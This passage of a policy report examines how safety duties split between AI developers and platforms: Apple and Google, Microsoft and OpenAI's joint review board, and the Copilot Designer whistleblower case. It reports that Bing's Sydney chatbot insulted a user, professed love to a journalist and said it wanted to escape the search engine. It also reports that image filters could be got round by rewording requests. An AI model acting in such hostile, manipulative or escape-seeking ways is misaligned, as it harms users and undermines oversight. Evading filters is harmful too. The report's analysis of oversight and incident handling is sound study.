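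Apple promised more detail in a technical report "later this summer," but the 2026 report had apparently not appeared by early December. Simon noted in late October that Apple had not published a model card for Core Advanced either. A model card is a standard summary of what a model is, and often of how its developer tested it. Apple released the previous year's report on July 17, 2025, about a month after its developer conference. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Apple, 2025) describes content filtering and separate evaluations for different regions, but it covers the previous generation of models, which Apple built before the Google deal. There are therefore no public safety results for any of the five models.

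Google's safety tests of Gemini can't fill this gap. A student model is usually smaller than its teacher, and Apple has trained this one further and put different filters around it, so it may refuse different requests than Gemini does.

Apple also lets app developers build on the on-device model, which adds another company to the chain. In its developer guide, Apple tells them to avoid using the model for basic math, code and logical reasoning. If a developer ignores this advice and their budgeting app gets someone's loan payments wrong, Apple can point to the guide. But developers have little control over the model. According to Simon, they can't pin their apps to one version of it, and Apple has stopped letting them add their own adapters, small add-ons that tune the model for a task. An app that worked well in testing could start making mistakes after its users install an Apple update,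 much as Hopkins and colleagues feared.

### What Private Cloud Compute hides from both companies

Private Cloud Compute is Apple's server system for requests too demanding for the device. Apple promises that the servers use a request only to answer it and keep nothing afterwards. Nobody, including staff with the highest level of access, is supposed to be able to look inside the servers while they process a request.

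Cloud Pro made this promise harder to keep because Google owns the machines. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the safeguards. The processors keep data encrypted while they work on it, so that Google can't read it. An Apple device trusts a server only if Apple has cryptographically approved the server's software. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware used for the service. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer of 2026.

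Apple therefore "retains complete control" over the software, wherever it runs. Google shouldn't be able to swap the model or loosen a filter on its own, whereas it isn't known whether OpenAI needs Apple's consent to change the model behind ChatGPT in Siri. Google's account of the project fits this division. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes chips, encryption and a serving platform, but doesn't discuss how the models behave. On these servers, Google acts more as an infrastructure provider than a model developer, even though its models helped to train what runs there.

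The other consequence is that neither company's employees can read past conversations to find dangerous answers that a guardrail missed. A guardrail can still block a request as it arrives, since it runs automatically on the server or the device. If a user reports that Siri recommended a harmful dose, a company with ordinary logs could search for everyone else who got the same advice, count them and perhaps warn them. Apple should have no logs of these conversations to search, whether the request went to a server or stayed on the phone.

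There may be exceptions. Apple doesn't explain in its post which technical statistics leave the servers, and a count of blocked requests could reveal a sudden problem without exposing anyone's words. Some users also volunteer their data. In October, MacRumors found a setting in Apple TV test software where Apple asks people to help improve "foundation models and Siri" by letting it collect their text and audio interactions. This is hard to reconcile with Apple's assurance in June that it doesn't train its foundation models on user interactions, unless Apple uses the material only for testing or the assurance doesn't cover volunteers. Volunteers are also an imperfect sample, because someone who asks Siri about suicide or drugs is probably less likely than most to share the conversation.

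That leaves complaints and outside testing. Users complain through the same form that Apple uses for ChatGPT in Siri, but Apple can investigate these complaints better because it sometimes records which version of its own model was used and can run that version again. However, people complain only about faults they notice. A user can see that Siri has insulted them, but may never learn that it misstated a tax deadline or made up a side effect.

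Apple has promised to publish the server software for inspection and to give security researchers access to live servers in a research mode. This is unusually open, but it is meant for checking Apple's privacy promises. Confirming that a server deletes every request doesn't show whether the models' answers are any good. Testing that means asking the models many questions, as Simon did on the Mac. Such testing doesn't require Apple's logs, but without version pinning, testers may be unable to reproduce a fault after the next update.

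### When Gemini's mistake becomes Apple's

In a hypothetical case, Gemini tends to recommend too short an interval between doses of a children's painkiller, and some of those answers end up in the material Apple uses for distillation. Google's users later notice the error, and Google corrects Gemini. Siri keeps giving the old advice because correcting a teacher model does not update a student model already trained on its answers. Apple has to find and correct the error separately.

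Apple's models might not inherit such an error. Apple's later training might remove it, or a guardrail might catch it. There are no public measurements of which of Gemini's faults, if any, Apple's models share, so the rest of this discussion is inference from how distillation works and what the companies have published.

Apple would learn of the error if its red teamers happened to test for it, if a parent complained, or if Google passed on a warning. Google knows that Apple used Gemini's outputs, so it has some reason to suspect that Apple's models share Gemini's faults. Google can't check Siri's requests, even those that its own machines process, but its staff could ask Siri the question on an iPhone.

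Once Apple knew about the mistake, it could add a filter and then retrain the model without Google's help. But Apple couldn't tell from a complaint alone where the mistake came from. If Google told Apple that Gemini had been wrong about children's doses, Apple could check the training material for similar errors about other drugs. Without that warning, Apple might fix only the one answer. Warnings from Apple would also help Google, because a fault that an iPhone user finds in Siri may also affect people who use Gemini directly.

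Cloud Pro could be a harder case. If it contains Google's own parameters, a fault might come from training that Apple didn't carry out and can't fully examine. Apple could still filter the model's answers, but it might need Google's help to remove the cause.

The January statement, Apple's two June posts and Google's post about the servers don't require either company to warn the other. They also leave open whether Apple can see Google's safety results, whether Google must supply corrected outputs, and whether Google has indemnified Apple. If the contract doesn't settle these points either, the user in the example depends on goodwill between two companies that compete in phones and assistants.

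### The launch, and the dispute with the EU

Siri AI arrived with iOS 27. Apple (2026) released that year's major software updates on September 14 and announced in October that older Apple TV models would get a test version of Siri AI. Simon's tests provide some early independent evidence about one of the released models, Core Advanced, which used little memory and energy but finished last of four models in math. Apple had already warned developers about math, so this poor performance doesn't amount to a safety incident.

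iPhone and iPad users in the European Union did not get Siri AI at launch, though Apple said in June that it would offer it there on the Mac and the Vision Pro headset. In Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), the company blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires Apple to give competitors access to the iPhone on equal terms. Apple argued that under the European Commission's "extreme interpretation," it would have to give any virtual assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections. It had proposed a technical solution that it would introduce over 18 months, and the Commission had turned it down. Apple gave no date for a launch, as Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, reported.

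The Commission disputes this account. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the decision was Apple's alone and that nothing in the law prevents Apple from introducing new products, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). He said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a compliant solution. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes him as saying that Apple was "simply unable" to develop a way of opening the system that met the EU's privacy and security requirements. Both sides claim to be protecting users' data, and it is hard to judge who is right because Apple's full proposal isn't public.

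Regnier also described Siri AI in passing as "powered by Google." Apple is unlikely to describe it that way, and the difference in wording could matter if a European regulator investigates a harmful answer and has to decide which company to question.

Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, discussed the dispute with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, in a video call on June 30. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Siri AI was still blocked on European iPhones the next day. The dispute is about competitors' access to the iPhone, and neither side has suggested that the models are unsafe. Europeans who use Siri AI on a Mac face the same possible faults as everyone else, but because fewer Europeans are using it, faults that appear mainly in European languages may take longer to discover.

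## Bing and the joint safety board: Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, through which they agreed to examine powerful new models together before releasing them. Neither of Apple's partnerships is known to include a joint safety review. The board had its first serious tests in 2022 and 2023, when Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into a chatbot for its search engine, Bing.

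### How the board was meant to work

Microsoft described its joint safety board with OpenAI in a document for the British government's AI Safety Summit in the fall of 2023. The companies set up the review process in 2021, before any law required one. A model that reached a capability threshold they had agreed on needed a review before its first release or its use in other products.

Teams from the two companies gave the board detailed documentation of how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The evidence could include attempts to provoke bad behavior and evaluations by outsiders. The board also reviewed the model's capabilities. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product, where it could add safeguards and measure whether they worked. By October 2023, several models, including GPT-4, had gone through the joint process.

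It is unclear who sat on the board, what the thresholds were, and whether one company's objection could stop the other. If approval required both companies, OpenAI could veto a product that Microsoft wanted to launch, but if the board only gave advice, Microsoft could launch it anyway. People from both companies have spoken of the board "approving" releases, which suggests a veto, but the contract is secret.

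### The India trial

Microsoft began testing a Bing chat feature, code-named Sydney, in India in late 2020. On November 23, 2022, a user, Deepa Gupta, complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had turned rude after being compared to a robot. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it allegedly replied that nobody would listen and "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm the replies were authentic but noted that they resembled what other users encountered the following February. Semafor found that another user had asked Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered seemed not to know what the complaint was about.

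A more serious allegation appeared in June 2024 in a New York Times story republished by the NZ Herald. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI's governance team, said some colleagues believed that the version of Bing tested in India in 2022 contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft started the test without the safety board's approval. He said the board then learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely, and did nothing to prevent a wider release. His account is partly hearsay, though he had worked at OpenAI and was prepared to forfeit about $1.7 million in equity rather than promise not to criticize it.

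Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw disputed the claims. He said that the India tests used no OpenAI models, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a "predecessor" to the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The Indian news outlet was summarizing an April 2026 New Yorker investigation based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. The investigation reportedly found that Microsoft ran the test without clearance and against OpenAI's advice. If Madhyamam's summary is right, Shaw's denial was wrong about the model. The reported confirmation doesn't cover the missing approval, and the evidence for that still comes from former OpenAI employees and the New Yorker's reporting.

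It is also unclear who at OpenAI knew. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leadership wasn't told at the time. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the test, unless the advice came from more junior staff. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, hadn't mentioned it, though that alone doesn't prove that Altman knew.

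Shaw's word "predecessor" also suggests that the board may have taken its later form only after the India test, even though Microsoft dates the review process to 2021. If so, Microsoft's staff might have doubted whether a small trial in one country counted as a release. The rule Microsoft published in 2023 seems to cover such a trial, since real users were talking to the model, but nobody outside the companies knows how the rule was worded in 2022.

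Microsoft could run the test because it presumably had the model on its own computers. OpenAI therefore had a say over Bing only if Microsoft asked first. Apple couldn't run such a test with ChatGPT, because OpenAI operates it.

### Bing chat's first two weeks

Microsoft presented the new Bing on February 7, 2023, and opened it to a limited group of users. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about building an early model into Bing, specifically that it could give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers. It isn't known whether OpenAI raised this through the safety board. If it did, the warning is somewhat at odds with Shaw's statement that the board's predecessor approved the release, though a company can express doubts and still consent.

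OpenAI wasn't always forthcoming either. According to the same Wall Street Journal report, as relayed by Business Standard, OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice before testing ChatGPT with the public. Microsoft was already integrating OpenAI's models into Bing. Some Microsoft employees feared that ChatGPT would overshadow Bing, while others thought Bing could benefit from how the public used ChatGPT.

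Before Bing's launch, Microsoft and OpenAI red-teamed the model together, and a separate team then tried to break the product over many rounds. Other testers used Bing as ordinary people would. Microsoft also developed measures for harmful content, answers unsupported by their sources, and "jailbreaks," prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. None of these would obviously catch a chatbot that starts out friendly and becomes hostile after an hour.

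In a two-hour conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, Bing's chatbot called itself Sydney and said it wanted to escape the search engine. It also told Roose that it loved him and claimed that he was unhappily married. The newspaper put the story on its front page.

The length of a conversation probably mattered because a language model generates each word from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Once one reply was hostile or lovesick, similar replies became more likely. Microsoft's instructions also became a smaller share of the text as the conversation grew. Microsoft later called the problem "conversational drift."

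Microsoft's first public response was a mild blog update on February 15, which said the company hadn't fully envisioned people using Bing for "social entertainment," according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*. Two days later, Microsoft limited users to five messages per chat and 50 per day, figures also reported in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. After five messages, users had to start a new chat, so the model no longer had the old conversation as input.

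On February 21 Microsoft relaxed the limits to six per chat and 60 per day. Jordi Ribas, its head of search and AI, explained that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model." Bing also began declining questions about its feelings or about Sydney. By February 22, less than a week after the first limits, Microsoft was bringing the chatbot to smartphones (Associated Press, *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes*, 2023).

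### Prevention and repair

ChatGPT had been public since November 2022 without becoming notorious for such behavior. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic, compared ChatGPT with Bing in an essay that Communications of the ACM republished. He considered them closely related, but ChatGPT had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training then makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. One explanation Marcus discussed was that Bing used a newer model, possibly GPT-4.

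Microsoft has since confirmed that Bing used GPT-4. Some outsiders suspect that the version Bing launched with had received less of this training than the one OpenAI released in March 2023. That would fit OpenAI's reported warning about an early model, but neither company has published enough to check this suspicion.

Both companies had chances to prevent the episode:

| Possible step | Who could take it | What happened |
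|---|---|---|
| Train the model further against hostile replies | OpenAI | The amount of training before launch is unknown |
| Withhold the model | OpenAI, if its contract allowed | Microsoft got the model despite OpenAI's reported warning |
| Refuse approval | The joint board or its predecessor | Approved, according to Microsoft |
| Act on the complaints from India | Microsoft | Microsoft missed at least some of them |
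| Delay the launch | Microsoft | Launched on February 7 |
| Limit the length of chats from the start | Microsoft | Added ten days after launch |

Microsoft had more of these chances, and the last one, a limit on messages, required no retraining and no help from OpenAI. Microsoft also wrote the system prompt, which Microsoft (2023) described as guiding Bing's behavior in line with its AI principles.

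Microsoft's executives argued that they couldn't have known. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, making a similar argument for testing products with the public. They have a point, since it is hard to anticipate everything a curious journalist might try for two hours. But testing with the public doesn't help much if nobody reads the complaints, and Gupta had posted the complaint eleven weeks before the launch. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, wrote that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type," and later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

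It is unclear which model answered Gupta, since Microsoft had also been testing older models in India. If it was GPT-4, the complaint was also early evidence of a problem in OpenAI's own unreleased model. If it was an older Microsoft model, the similarity to February's replies suggests that something in Microsoft's design of Sydney contributed to both. Either way, people at both companies could have used the information on Microsoft's support forum.

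Microsoft quickly made a repair that users could see, a limit on chat length. The limit didn't change what the model had learned, and it also cut off people having long, harmless conversations. By October 2023, Microsoft was presenting such limits as one of Bing's regular safeguards.

### Disputes inside OpenAI

A joint board can protect the public only if the companies submit their models to it and report its decisions accurately. At OpenAI there were disputes about both.

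In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the joint board had approved only one. The directors were supposed to supervise Altman, but they evidently relied on him to tell them what the joint board had decided.

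The second dispute was over whether a model needed review at all. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. In a video deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Murati was asked whether Altman was telling the truth, and she answered "no." The model was reportedly GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023.

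There is a reasonable case that GPT-4 Turbo didn't need a new review. The board reviewed models that crossed a capability threshold, and OpenAI had built GPT-4 Turbo largely to lower the cost of abilities the board had already examined. However, the model could also take in far more text at once than the original GPT-4, and Microsoft had good reason to want that tested after Bing's trouble with long conversations. Murati's complaint was about Altman's account of the legal advice, not whether the exemption made sense.

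Murati spoke under oath, so her account is stronger evidence than most of what is known about the board. It is still one person's account of a conversation with a former boss, and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she also accused Altman of undermining her. A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's turn to for-profit business, so the verdict doesn't settle the dispute over the review.

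If these accounts are right, each company could avoid the board's review. Microsoft could release a model to users without asking for it, and OpenAI could decide that a model didn't need it.

### The October 2025 agreement

Microsoft and OpenAI revised their partnership agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit business. According to their joint announcement, the new agreement extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The rights also covered, "with appropriate safety guardrails," models that OpenAI might build after reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most work. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

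The announcement didn't mention the Deployment Safety Board, and it left open what makes a guardrail appropriate and which company decides. The panel's job was to verify a milestone that affects the companies' commercial rights, which is different from judging whether a product is safe to release. The contract is longer and secret, so it may contain safety terms that the companies left out of the announcement.

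It is unclear whether the joint board still reviews releases. Each company has its own process, which could supplement the board or replace it. OpenAI's nonprofit has a Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI said in 2024 could delay a release over safety concerns. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) describes the committee's role as overseeing risk management at OpenAI and asks the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results," of which the joint board has offered little. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site, doubts that the nonprofit can be an independent check, because nine of its 11 directors also sit on the for-profit company's board.

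OpenAI's safety work now extends well beyond the decision to release a model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers containing models during research, monitoring them closely when its own staff use them, and guarding against misuse after release. Microsoft reviews how models are used as well as the models themselves. According to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* filing, product teams must notify its Office of Responsible AI about sensitive uses, such as those that affect people's physical safety or human rights.

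A board shared with OpenAI would cover less of Microsoft's business than it did in 2023, because Copilot now also uses Anthropic's models.

### Is joint approval a good idea?

Joint review could close the gap that Cobbe and colleagues described between the developer's knowledge of training and the platform's knowledge of use. For example, the board could notice before a release that a model tested in short exchanges will be used in a product that encourages long conversations.

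A second reviewer can also catch what the first missed, but this depends on how different the two reviews are. Suppose each company misses one serious fault in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same fault only one time in 25. If both rely on the same tests and documents, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the second review may add almost nothing. Microsoft and OpenAI prepared material together for the joint board, so Microsoft's separate review of the finished product was probably the more independent check. Neither review prevented Sydney's behavior in February 2023.

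The two companies also wanted similar things. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and was eager to challenge Google in search, while OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and computers. Either company might hesitate to block a release that its partner badly wanted. Kokotajlo had the impression that the safety procedures, including the joint board, rarely slowed anything down. That could mean the board was weak, or that it saw few models it had reason to stop.

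The main objection to joint approval is that neither company is clearly responsible for the decision. OpenAI can say that it warned Microsoft about Bing, and Microsoft can say that a joint body approved the release. Both can be true, and an injured user still wouldn't know which company to hold responsible. Sharing approval may also increase a platform's legal exposure. One lawsuit alleges that Microsoft approved a later OpenAI release after shortened testing. A platform that fears such claims might prefer to leave approval to the developer, even though the platform's knowledge of the product would improve the review.

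This objection is weaker if the companies divide the powers in advance. They could require both companies to approve a release, let either one stop a product alone, and send every decision in writing to both companies' directors. Toner could then have seen which enhancements to GPT-4 the joint board had approved. Microsoft's limits on Bing also show the value of leaving emergency repairs to one company. Nothing in the public record suggests that Microsoft waited for the joint board before it cut chats to five messages.

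## Copilot Designer: a safety report passed between two companies

Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board reviewed models before release, but one case from December 2023 suggests that the companies didn't have a good process for handling faults found afterwards. Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, reported that people could get around some of the safeguards on DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. Microsoft had built DALL-E 3 into Copilot Designer, which it launched in March 2023 as Bing Image Creator, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

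Jones didn't work on the product and tested it in his spare time. His letters are the main record of the case. He attached the earlier ones to a letter to Microsoft's board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024). The letters give only Jones's side of the dispute, although the companies' statements confirm parts of his account.

### Two weeks in December

On December 1, Jones told his managers about the flaw, and they had him report it through Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. The team behind the system replied the same day. According to the text Jones gave GeekWire, the team checked for threats to Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts, found none, and suggested he send feedback through OpenAI's website. It then closed the case.

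That was a reasonable answer from a team that protects a network. But Microsoft was offering the image generator to the public under its own name, and once the case was closed, nobody at Microsoft was clearly in charge of the report.

Jones submitted the details on OpenAI's website on December 9 and heard nothing. On December 14 he published an open letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3 in OpenAI's own products and in the service it sold to other companies. He wrote that the flaw could still be exploited that morning, but he didn't explain how.

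Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board at the time, so Jones told his managers about the letter. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded he delete it immediately and would email its reasons. Jones deleted the letter, but he says the explanation never came. In March he still didn't know whether anyone at Microsoft had given the letter to OpenAI's board.

Microsoft may have had a good reason. Software companies ask people who find a flaw to keep quiet until there is a fix, and Jones had given OpenAI only five days. But his letter left out the technique. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers wanted to protect users or avoid bad press.

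### Letters to lawmakers, the FTC and the board

In late January 2024, sexually explicit fake images of Taylor Swift spread online. The news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group that used Microsoft Designer among other tools. Microsoft said the origin of the images was unclear but that it had strengthened its safeguards. On January 30, Jones wrote to Washington State's attorney general, both of its U.S. senators and one of its U.S. representatives. He called the Swift images an example of the abuse he had worried about. No public evidence shows that the people who made them used the technique he had reported.

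On February 14 he asked Microsoft in an internal post to take Copilot Designer offline temporarily. The post drew more than 70,000 views. On March 6 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, and to a committee of Microsoft's board. By then he had collected more than 200 troubling images.

In December, Jones had reported a way that someone could deliberately bypass the safeguards. He now added that Copilot Designer sometimes put sexualized women into pictures when the user had asked for something harmless. OpenAI had disclosed a similar tendency in an early version of DALL-E 3 in October 2023. Jones wanted Microsoft to warn users and to change the Android app's age rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+." The FTC confirmed that it had received his letter but declined to comment further, O'Brien (2024) reported in *Microsoft whistleblower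 sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*.

The letter to the board also described how Microsoft handled such reports. Its Office of Responsible AI had an email address that reached five people. Jones got no tracking number and knew of no deadline for a reply. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office didn't forward reports about the product to the people who ran it. Jones's experience may not have been unusual. The artist Josh McDuffie also said he had spent weeks reporting a way around the tool's filters without getting a response, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024).

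### The companies' replies

Microsoft told GeekWire in January that Jones's techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image products. OpenAI also said the technique didn't bypass its safety systems.

Microsoft first said it had recommended its internal reporting channels to Jones. It later added that it had encouraged him to use OpenAI's channels, because his report concerned an OpenAI product, and that a senior product leader had passed the report on. OpenAI said it had investigated as soon as it received the report, but neither company gave a date.

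Jones could have been mistaken. The technique could also have stopped working before the companies tried it, or the filters could have worked as designed and let through pictures that Jones thought they should stop. Neither company has published its tests, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right. The denials cover only the technique in his report and came before his March complaint about harmless requests.

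OpenAI may well have investigated without telling Jones. To him, that would have looked the same as neglect, and he could not have corrected a tester who misunderstood the technique.

### Microsoft blocks some requests

By March 8, two days after the letters to the FTC and the board, Microsoft had changed the tool. The Decoder, citing CNBC, reports that the tool had begun blocking several phrases connected with abortion and cannabis. It also refused requests for pictures of children with assault rifles and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. Other problems remained, including images of violent car crashes and copyrighted Disney characters.

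Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* found that rewording a blocked request could still get it through. According to the refusal message, the tool might block harmless requests by mistake.

A Microsoft spokesperson described the changes as additional controls to strengthen its safety filters. Microsoft could add these guardrails without waiting for OpenAI to retrain DALL-E 3. Jones told O'Brien that the "core issue" was OpenAI's model, but that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems in Copilot Designer.

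This weakens Microsoft's reason for sending Jones to OpenAI, since Microsoft could do much to protect its own users, as OpenAI had done for ChatGPT's. It also weakens the case for his first demand, because suspending DALL-E 3 everywhere would have taken the model away from ChatGPT users who had better protection. His February proposal to suspend only Copilot Designer was more proportionate.

The March blocks came fourteen weeks after Jones's first report. Neither company has linked them to the December flaw, so the interval doesn't measure how long Microsoft took to fix it.

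### How software companies handle a reported flaw

Over decades, software companies have developed a practice for handling outside reports of security flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor confirms and fixes the flaw, and the two agree on when to publish. OpenAI's policy for flaws in its own systems follows this pattern (OpenAI, 2025). The company aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, assesses the severity, and asks the finder to stay silent until it has a fix or an adequate stopgap. The policy is newer than Jones's report and excludes model behavior such as jailbreaks. Had it applied, OpenAI's target would have been to acknowledge his report by December 13, the day before he went public.

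Some flaws also get a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue so that every affected company can refer to the same problem. OpenAI generally reserves CVE numbers for flaws in software it distributes, so a fault on its own servers probably wouldn't get one.

Deadlines give whoever finds a flaw some leverage. When Anthropic finds a flaw in another organization's software, it aims to share the details after 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days otherwise, or sooner if a patch comes out. OpenAI allows itself to disclose a flaw if it and the other company disagree materially about severity or patching. A 30-day limit starting with Jones's first report would have ended on December 31.

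AI companies are much less consistent about harmful output. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Policies treated flaws described in traditional security terms as in scope 90% of the time, compared with 45% for harmful or unsafe outputs and 27% for jailbreaks. Yet most of the real-world incidents in the study concerned content safety.

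### Why harmful output is harder to fix

A software flaw usually appears every time under the same conditions, but an image generator makes a different picture each time. Suppose it adds a sexualized figure to one picture in 50. A tester who makes ten pictures will see nothing wrong 82% of the time, since 0.98<sup>10</sup> is about 0.82. The tester would need to make about 150 pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A company that tries a reported request only a few times may therefore conclude in good faith that nothing is wrong.

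It is just as hard to tell whether a repair has worked. If a new filter halves the rate of bad pictures to one in 100, a batch of 150 will still include at least one 78% of the time. The companies would have to count failures before and after the repair and agree on a rate at which they can close the case, since even one in 100 means 10,000 bad pictures in every million.

People also disagree about severity. A flaw that exposes somebody's email is clearly serious, while a bloody picture of a car crash might be acceptable in a film but not in a children's app. Microsoft rates security flaws in AI systems from low to critical, but it classifies content problems only as in or out of scope for investigation. Two companies with different products could reasonably rate the same picture differently, and neither will act if each waits for the other to call it serious.

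These are good reasons not to copy the software rules unchanged, but they don't excuse losing track of a report. A company can acknowledge a report and assign it to someone before anyone has reproduced the fault.

### A process that covers both companies

Microsoft and OpenAI would have needed to agree in advance on one place to send reports, a named owner for each report, deadlines, authority to suspend the feature, and notice to the other company.

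Jones tried his managers, the security system, OpenAI's website and the Office of Responsible AI. People who report AI flaws commonly have to contact each recipient separately, as he did. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents in *FLARE-AI* and found that recipients don't share reports with other affected groups by default. They built a form that can send a single report to several companies and incident databases.

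Developers have said that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version and the product the person used it in, but most reporting systems collect only the model's name. In Jones's case the product mattered because Copilot Designer and ChatGPT had different safeguards. Users rarely know the version, so the platform should add it. A shared reporting system also needs an exception for child sexual abuse images, because passing on the evidence can itself be illegal.

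The platform company is usually the sensible choice to be responsible for a safety report, because its name is on the product and, in a built-in integration, it generally has the records. It should remain responsible while the model developer works on the model, so that referring a report to OpenAI doesn't close the case at Microsoft.

One deadline won't suit both a temporary filter, which may take days, and retraining, which may take months. Separate deadlines would stop the slow repair from delaying the quick one. (Some laws set their own deadlines for serious incidents.)

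Somebody also has to be able to switch the feature off. In February 2024 Google, which owned both the model and the product, stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones, but left the rest of the chatbot running. Microsoft could probably have suspended Copilot Designer without OpenAI's consent, but the engineer who wanted to suspend it had no authority to do so, and management kept it running. Suspension would also take the tool away from people who use it harmlessly, so the companies should decide beforehand what would justify it, and whether to switch off one kind of picture or the whole tool.

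Microsoft and OpenAI have to notify each other, because a fault that Microsoft finds in DALL-E 3 may affect ChatGPT and OpenAI's other customers, and Microsoft needs to know what OpenAI concludes. Microsoft says one of its product leaders shared Jones's report, but a routine notice would leave a dated record. One of the companies should also tell the person who found the fault the result.

### Reporting channels in 2026

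Microsoft now has a better channel for receiving such reports. Its Security Response Center, which handles flaws across the company's products, accepts reports of harmful content under the label "AI derived harm." Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* asks for the conversation ID, which should help staff find the exact exchange. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company formalized its incident response plans for 13 topics in 2025. Microsoft also has its own image models, so some faults in its image tools no longer involve another company.

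In March 2026, OpenAI started a Safety Bug Bounty that pays for some reports of misuse and safety risks that don't count as security flaws. Its safety and security teams can reroute reports to each other (OpenAI, 2026), so someone who submits to the wrong program doesn't have to start again.

| Type of fault | Microsoft's Copilot rules | OpenAI's safety program |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaw in the product | Severity rating; bounty of $250 to $30,000 if eligible | Belongs in OpenAI's separate security program |
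| Flaw in an OpenAI model | Typically no bounty; the finder should go to OpenAI | Depends on the type of flaw |
| Harmful text or images | Accepts reports; no severity rating and typically no bounty | Excludes jailbreaks; may pay if there is a direct path to harm and a specific remedy |
| Outside text hijacks an AI agent | Critical if it can steal another user's data without a click | In scope if it works at least half the time |

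Microsoft still tells people to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model "directly to OpenAI," much as its security team told Jones to do in 2023. An outsider who gets a harmful picture from Copilot can't easily tell whether the model, Microsoft's instructions or a filter caused it. If they guess that it was the model and their report describes a jailbreak, OpenAI's safety program excludes jailbreaks too, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programs for particular harms.

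A company may still consider a report that its bounty program excludes, and both companies accept reports of harmful content through other forms. But neither company promises in its bounty rules to forward a report to the other. Apple's complaint form, by contrast, lets a user share a complaint about ChatGPT in Siri with OpenAI without filing it twice.

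## Claude and Grok on Microsoft's platforms: what the contracts say

Microsoft offers models from several competing developers, and the contract that governs a model's use depends on both the model and the Microsoft product it runs in. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, has offered Anthropic's Claude under two different contracts. The product looked much the same to workers after the contract changed, but their employers' rights changed considerably.

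### Claude on Anthropic's terms

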